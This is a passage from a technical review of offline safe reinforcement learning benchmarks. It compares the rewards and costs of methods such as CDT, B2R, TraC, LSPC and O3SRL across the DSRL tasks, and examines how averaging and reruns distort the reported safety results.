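| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
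| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

Safe cloning was the only method with an average cost below 1 in all three simulators. It stayed within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks according to Liu and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it did so on every task. CDT earned more reward and met the limit on 21 tasks. Cloning all the data met it on seven.

The methods based on value estimates were erratic. On one task where a car has to press buttons, CPQ had a normalised cost of 12.51, or roughly 430 per episode, although no recorded episode had a cost above 300. In MetaDrive it was almost perfectly safe, but its reward was negative, below the bottom of the scale. A car that barely drives will pass DSRL's safety test, so the cost is only informative alongside the reward.

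The simulator also affected the results. The circle tasks in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym are defined almost identically, but safe cloning had a cost of 0.84 with BulletSafetyGym's car and costs of 1.38 and 3.38 on SafetyGymnasium's two versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps make safe behaviour harder to learn.

### A speed limit for D4RL's robots

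The velocity tasks are the closest to D4RL because they use Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with an added speed limit. Each cell again shows reward, then cost.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 0.97 / 13.10 | 0.65 / 6.39 | 0.79 / 3.88 |
| Cloning, safe data | 0.88 / 0.54 | 0.36 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
| CDT | 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.06 |
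| BCQ-Lag | 1.05 / 18.21 | 0.78 / 5.02 | 0.79 / 0.17 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.98 / 6.58 | 0.34 / 5.86 | 0.86 / 3.10 |
| CPQ | 0.29 / 0.74 | 0.14 / 2.11 | 0.04 / 0.21 |
| COptiDICE | 0.65 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 1.51 | 0.12 / 0.74 |

In HalfCheetah, CDT and the agent that cloned all the data earned almost the same reward, 1.00 and 0.97, so they would look about equally good on a benchmark that measures only return, such as D4RL. But the clone's average cost was 13.1 times the limit, while CDT's was 0.01 times the limit.

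The clone's average cost was also higher than that of any episode it had learned from. Its normalised cost of 13.1 corresponds to about 450 per episode, and the highest in the HalfCheetah data is 250. The sharp threshold is a likely reason. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, a cheetah that runs steadily at 99% of the limit has a cost of 0, while one at 101% has a cost of up to 1,000. Many of the recorded agents had learned to run close to the limit, so a small imitation error could keep the clone just above it for hundreds of steps.

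The robots differ in how much an agent can gain from the unsafe episodes. In Hopper, CDT earned 0.63 within the limit, while safe cloning earned 0.36. In Walker2d, safe cloning earned as much as cloning all the episodes, so a more elaborate method could gain little more.

The velocity data leave out some kinds of unsafe agent. The highest recorded costs are round numbers (200, 250 or 300, depending on the robot), which suggests that Liu and colleagues removed episodes with higher costs. Each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, so even the worst HalfCheetah episode stays within the limit for three quarters of its steps. An agent trained only for speed, like D4RL's expert, would probably exceed the limit most of the time.

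### Why small cost errors matter near a limit

A cost limit of 20 over a 1,000-step episode allows an average of 0.02 per step. If an agent underestimates its cost by 0.005 per step, the error adds up to 5 over the episode, a quarter of the limit.

In methods that use an adjustable penalty on cost, a small estimation error can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose an agent's true cost is 22 and the algorithm estimates 19. The estimate is below the limit of 20, so the algorithm keeps lowering the penalty until the agent has no reason to avoid cost. If the true cost is 18 and the estimate is 21, the penalty keeps rising, and the agent gives up reward to reduce a cost that was already acceptable. CPQ has no adjustable penalty, but its all-or-nothing cost test is just as sensitive to small errors. Liu and colleagues blame such errors for all four methods' swings between recklessness and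 excessive caution.

CDT avoids value estimates but has a related weakness. When a user asks for a cost of 40, the network can draw directly only on recorded episodes with a cost of about 40, which may be few. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simplified driving task that penalises speeds above 10. An agent trained only on examples of driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one trained on a range of safe speeds drove smoothly and stayed below it.

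Their method, B2R, deletes the episodes that exceed the cost limit and adds a constant to the remaining cost at each step of the others, so that each starts at the limit. For example, if the limit is 40, the remaining cost in an episode with a total cost of 15 originally falls from 15 to 0. B2R adds 25, so it falls from 40 to 25 instead. The recorded actions stay the same, but a request for 40 now matches every safe episode. In tests on nine tasks, agents trained without this shift had higher costs on nearly all of them and frequently broke the limit, with no gain in reward.

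Su and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the agent's planned cost is far enough below the limit to allow for its accumulated prediction errors. It therefore offers little protection to an agent that aims for the limit.

### How averages hide violations

Suppose an agent has total costs of 40, 32 and 32 under limits of 80, 40 and 20. Its normalised costs are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6, which average 0.97, so it counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 60%. An agent that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 34 also counts as safe, because its normalised costs are 0.43, 0.85 and 1.7, which average 0.99.

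Averaging over training runs causes the same problem. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports results for O3SRL, a 2025 method, under a single cost limit of 5, and gives the spread across three training runs. In the task where a drone runs between boundaries, O3SRL's average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, and these figures fit two runs near 0 and a third at about twice the limit. In the ball's circle task, CPQ's average was 1.11 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.92, which fits two runs near 0 and a third at 3.3 times the limit. Both methods probably produced two safe agents and one unsafe agent, but the rule classes O3SRL as safe and CPQ as unsafe.

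Averages over tasks can hide even larger violations. TraC, introduced in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025), passes in SafetyGymnasium with an average cost of 0.92. But Su and colleagues list its costs by task, including 2.5 on the HalfCheetah speed-limit task and 3.21 on the Swimmer one.

The choice of tasks also affects whether an agent passes. CDT's average cost over all 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks is 1.06, which fails. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used 11 of these tasks, leaving out every point-robot task and both of the car's circle tasks. Over those 11, the same CDT results average 0.85, which passes.

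Average rewards can also mislead, because they include rewards from unsafe agents. Gong and colleagues point out that CDT's high average reward in MetaDrive depends on two tasks where it exceeded the cost limit. Without those two tasks, its average falls from 0.42 to 0.29.

Counting the runs that met each limit would reveal most of these cases, but the papers discussed here generally report at most a count of tasks.

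### Newer methods under the standard limits

Several later methods train more stably because they avoid training a policy against a changing penalty weight on cost. LSPC, by Koirala and colleagues, first trains a network that turns a random code into an action. The training gives more weight to recorded actions with low future cost, so codes near zero produce typical safe actions. LSPC then trains a second network to choose the code that leads to the most reward within a small range around zero.

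TraC sorts whole episodes into two groups. The desirable group contains the safe episodes with the highest returns, and the undesirable group contains all unsafe episodes and some safe ones with low returns. TraC gives each episode a score:

score = Σ γᵗ α log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a clone trained on the whole dataset, and α sets the scale. The score is high if the new policy is more likely than the clone to repeat the episode's actions. Training raises the scores of desirable episodes and lowers those of undesirable ones, so the unsafe data serve as examples of what to avoid. When Gong and colleagues skipped the step that trains the clone, the average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

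The table also includes CORSDICE, in which Kim and colleagues corrected the cost estimates of earlier reweighting methods. Each method's results come from its own developers.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, safe data (2023) | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| LSPC | 0.40 / 0.27 (11 tasks) | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 28 of 28 |
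| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | All in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive |
| CORSDICE | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 38 of 38 |
| B2R | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 35 of 38 |

Most of the apparent progress is in MetaDrive, where the average reward rose from 0.18 to as much as 0.72. In SafetyGymnasium, the newer methods are only 0.06 to 0.08 ahead of safe cloning on the full set of tasks. LSPC is only 0.02 ahead there, earning 0.40 on a subset of 11 tasks where safe cloning earns 0.38.

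The three tasks B2R failed were the car's two circle tasks in SafetyGymnasium and the ant's circle task in BulletSafetyGym. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to data in which high rewards come with high costs and careful examples are scarce. CORSDICE met the cost limit on all three tasks, but its reward on one of the car's tasks was −0.05, so it had learned almost nothing useful there.

LSPC does not use the cost limit in training, so a user gets the same agent whatever the limit is. In SafetyGymnasium its average total cost is only about 9, which leaves most of a limit of 80 unused. DSRL's cost score does not penalize this caution, so its downside appears only as lower reward.

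### Tighter limits and changing budgets

Many methods that meet the standard limits fail to meet stricter ones. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested nine methods on the BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 5. CDT met it on two of the eight tasks, down from five under the standard limits, and safe cloning met it on one, down from six.

O3SRL penalises cost using a weight, but chooses the weight differently from earlier methods. It picks from five fixed weights between 0 and 5 and changes its choice every ten training steps, favouring weights for which the agent's value, after subtracting the weighted cost, is low. If the agent is over the cost limit, high weights reduce its value most, so O3SRL chooses them more often. O3SRL does not need a separate estimate of the policy's cost, which is where the errors described above tend to arise.

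The comparison includes two other methods from 2025. CAPS trains several policies with different balances of reward and cost, and switches between them according to the cost limit at test time. CCAC takes the limit as an input to both its policy and value networks, so one agent can work under many limits. The table gives reward, then cost, under the limit of 5.

| Task | CCAC | CAPS | FISOR | O3SRL |
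|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 1.28 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Car, run | 1.82 / 24.57 | 0.97 / 0.11 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Drone, run | 0.50 / 16.29 | 0.41 / 5.70 | 0.31 / 2.52 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
| Ant, run | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 2.03 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.33 / 0.14 |
| Ball, circle | 0.47 / 10.19 | 0.33 / 0.01 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.06 |
| Car, circle | 0.70 / 1.61 | 0.40 / 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
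| Drone, circle | 0.43 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| Ant, circle | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.00 |

O3SRL is the only method that is safe on all eight tasks by DSRL's rule, although one of its drone runs was probably unsafe. It also earned more reward on average than CAPS and FISOR. CCAC's results varied most. Its standard deviation of 17.65 on the ball's circle task is consistent with two runs with costs near 0 and one with a cost about 30 times the limit, so training CCAC once could produce either a safe or an unsafe agent.

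These costs are not comparable with those in the previous table. A total cost of 8 gives a normalized cost of 1.6 when the limit is 5, but it would be within all three of the standard limits for BulletSafetyGym.

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) add the remaining cost budget to the agent's state. Their method, BCRL, estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action and rules out any action for which that cost exceeds the remaining budget. If the lowest future cost after an action is 35, for example, BCRL would rule the action out with 30 left in the budget but allow it with 40. The agent then seeks reward among the remaining actions, with no penalty for cost.

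In a task without randomness, the budget δ changes after each step by the rule

δ ← (δ − cost) / γ

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. If the agent has a budget of 30, incurs a cost of 3, and γ is 0.9, its new budget is 27 / 0.9 = 30. Tracking the exact remainder does not work in a random environment, so BCRL tracks a different quantity there. Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL matches or outperforms earlier methods on DSRL and on a ship-navigation task built from recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait.

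### Reruns that miss the published results

Kim and colleagues reran most of the 2023 baselines, training each one five times, and some of their results are very different from the 2023 results. Each cell shows reward, then cost.

| Task and method | Published in 2023 | Rerun by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah velocity, cloning all data | 0.97 / 13.10 | 0.89 / 2.57 |
| HalfCheetah velocity, BCQ-Lag | 1.05 / 18.21 | 0.90 / 1.16 |
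| Ant velocity, cloning all data | 0.98 / 3.72 | 0.98 / 4.73 |
| Point robot, first circle task, cloning all data | 0.79 / 3.98 | 0.78 / 4.80 |
| MetaDrive average, cloning safe data | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.18 |

Different cost limits could explain part of the gap, but a single looser limit for SafetyGymnasium would have lowered the costs of all its tasks, and cloning's cost fell by four fifths in HalfCheetah but rose in the other two SafetyGymnasium tasks. Training differences may account for much of the change, because the sharp speed threshold makes HalfCheetah's cost especially sensitive to small differences between trained agents.

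Results for later methods also differ between papers. Gong and colleagues report an average reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.55 for TraC in MetaDrive, while Su and colleagues list 0.35 and 0.05. B2R's reward of 0.72 is about twice the TraC reward that Su and colleagues list, but only about a third higher than the original 0.53. The FISOR paper reports costs of 0.00 and 0.55 on the ball and drone run tasks under a tight limit, but in the O3SRL comparison FISOR exceeded the limit of 5 on both.

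Some errors come from copying. For the drone's run task, Su and colleagues list 0.42 and 2.47 for BCQ-Lag, but Liu and colleagues published those figures for BEAR-Lag. They published 0.72 and 5.54 for BCQ-Lag.

Recent progress looks smaller when measured against the rerun of the safe-cloning baseline. Koirala and colleagues and Su and colleagues both compare their MetaDrive rewards of 0.72 with safe cloning's 2023 figure of 0.18, a fourfold improvement. Against the rerun figure of 0.45, the improvement is 60%, if the cost limits were similar. Part of the 2023 average also looks doubtful. Safe cloning had a cost of 3.25 on hard roads with sparse traffic, but 0.40 and 0.22 on the same roads with more traffic. In the rerun, its cost on the sparse-traffic task was 0.19.
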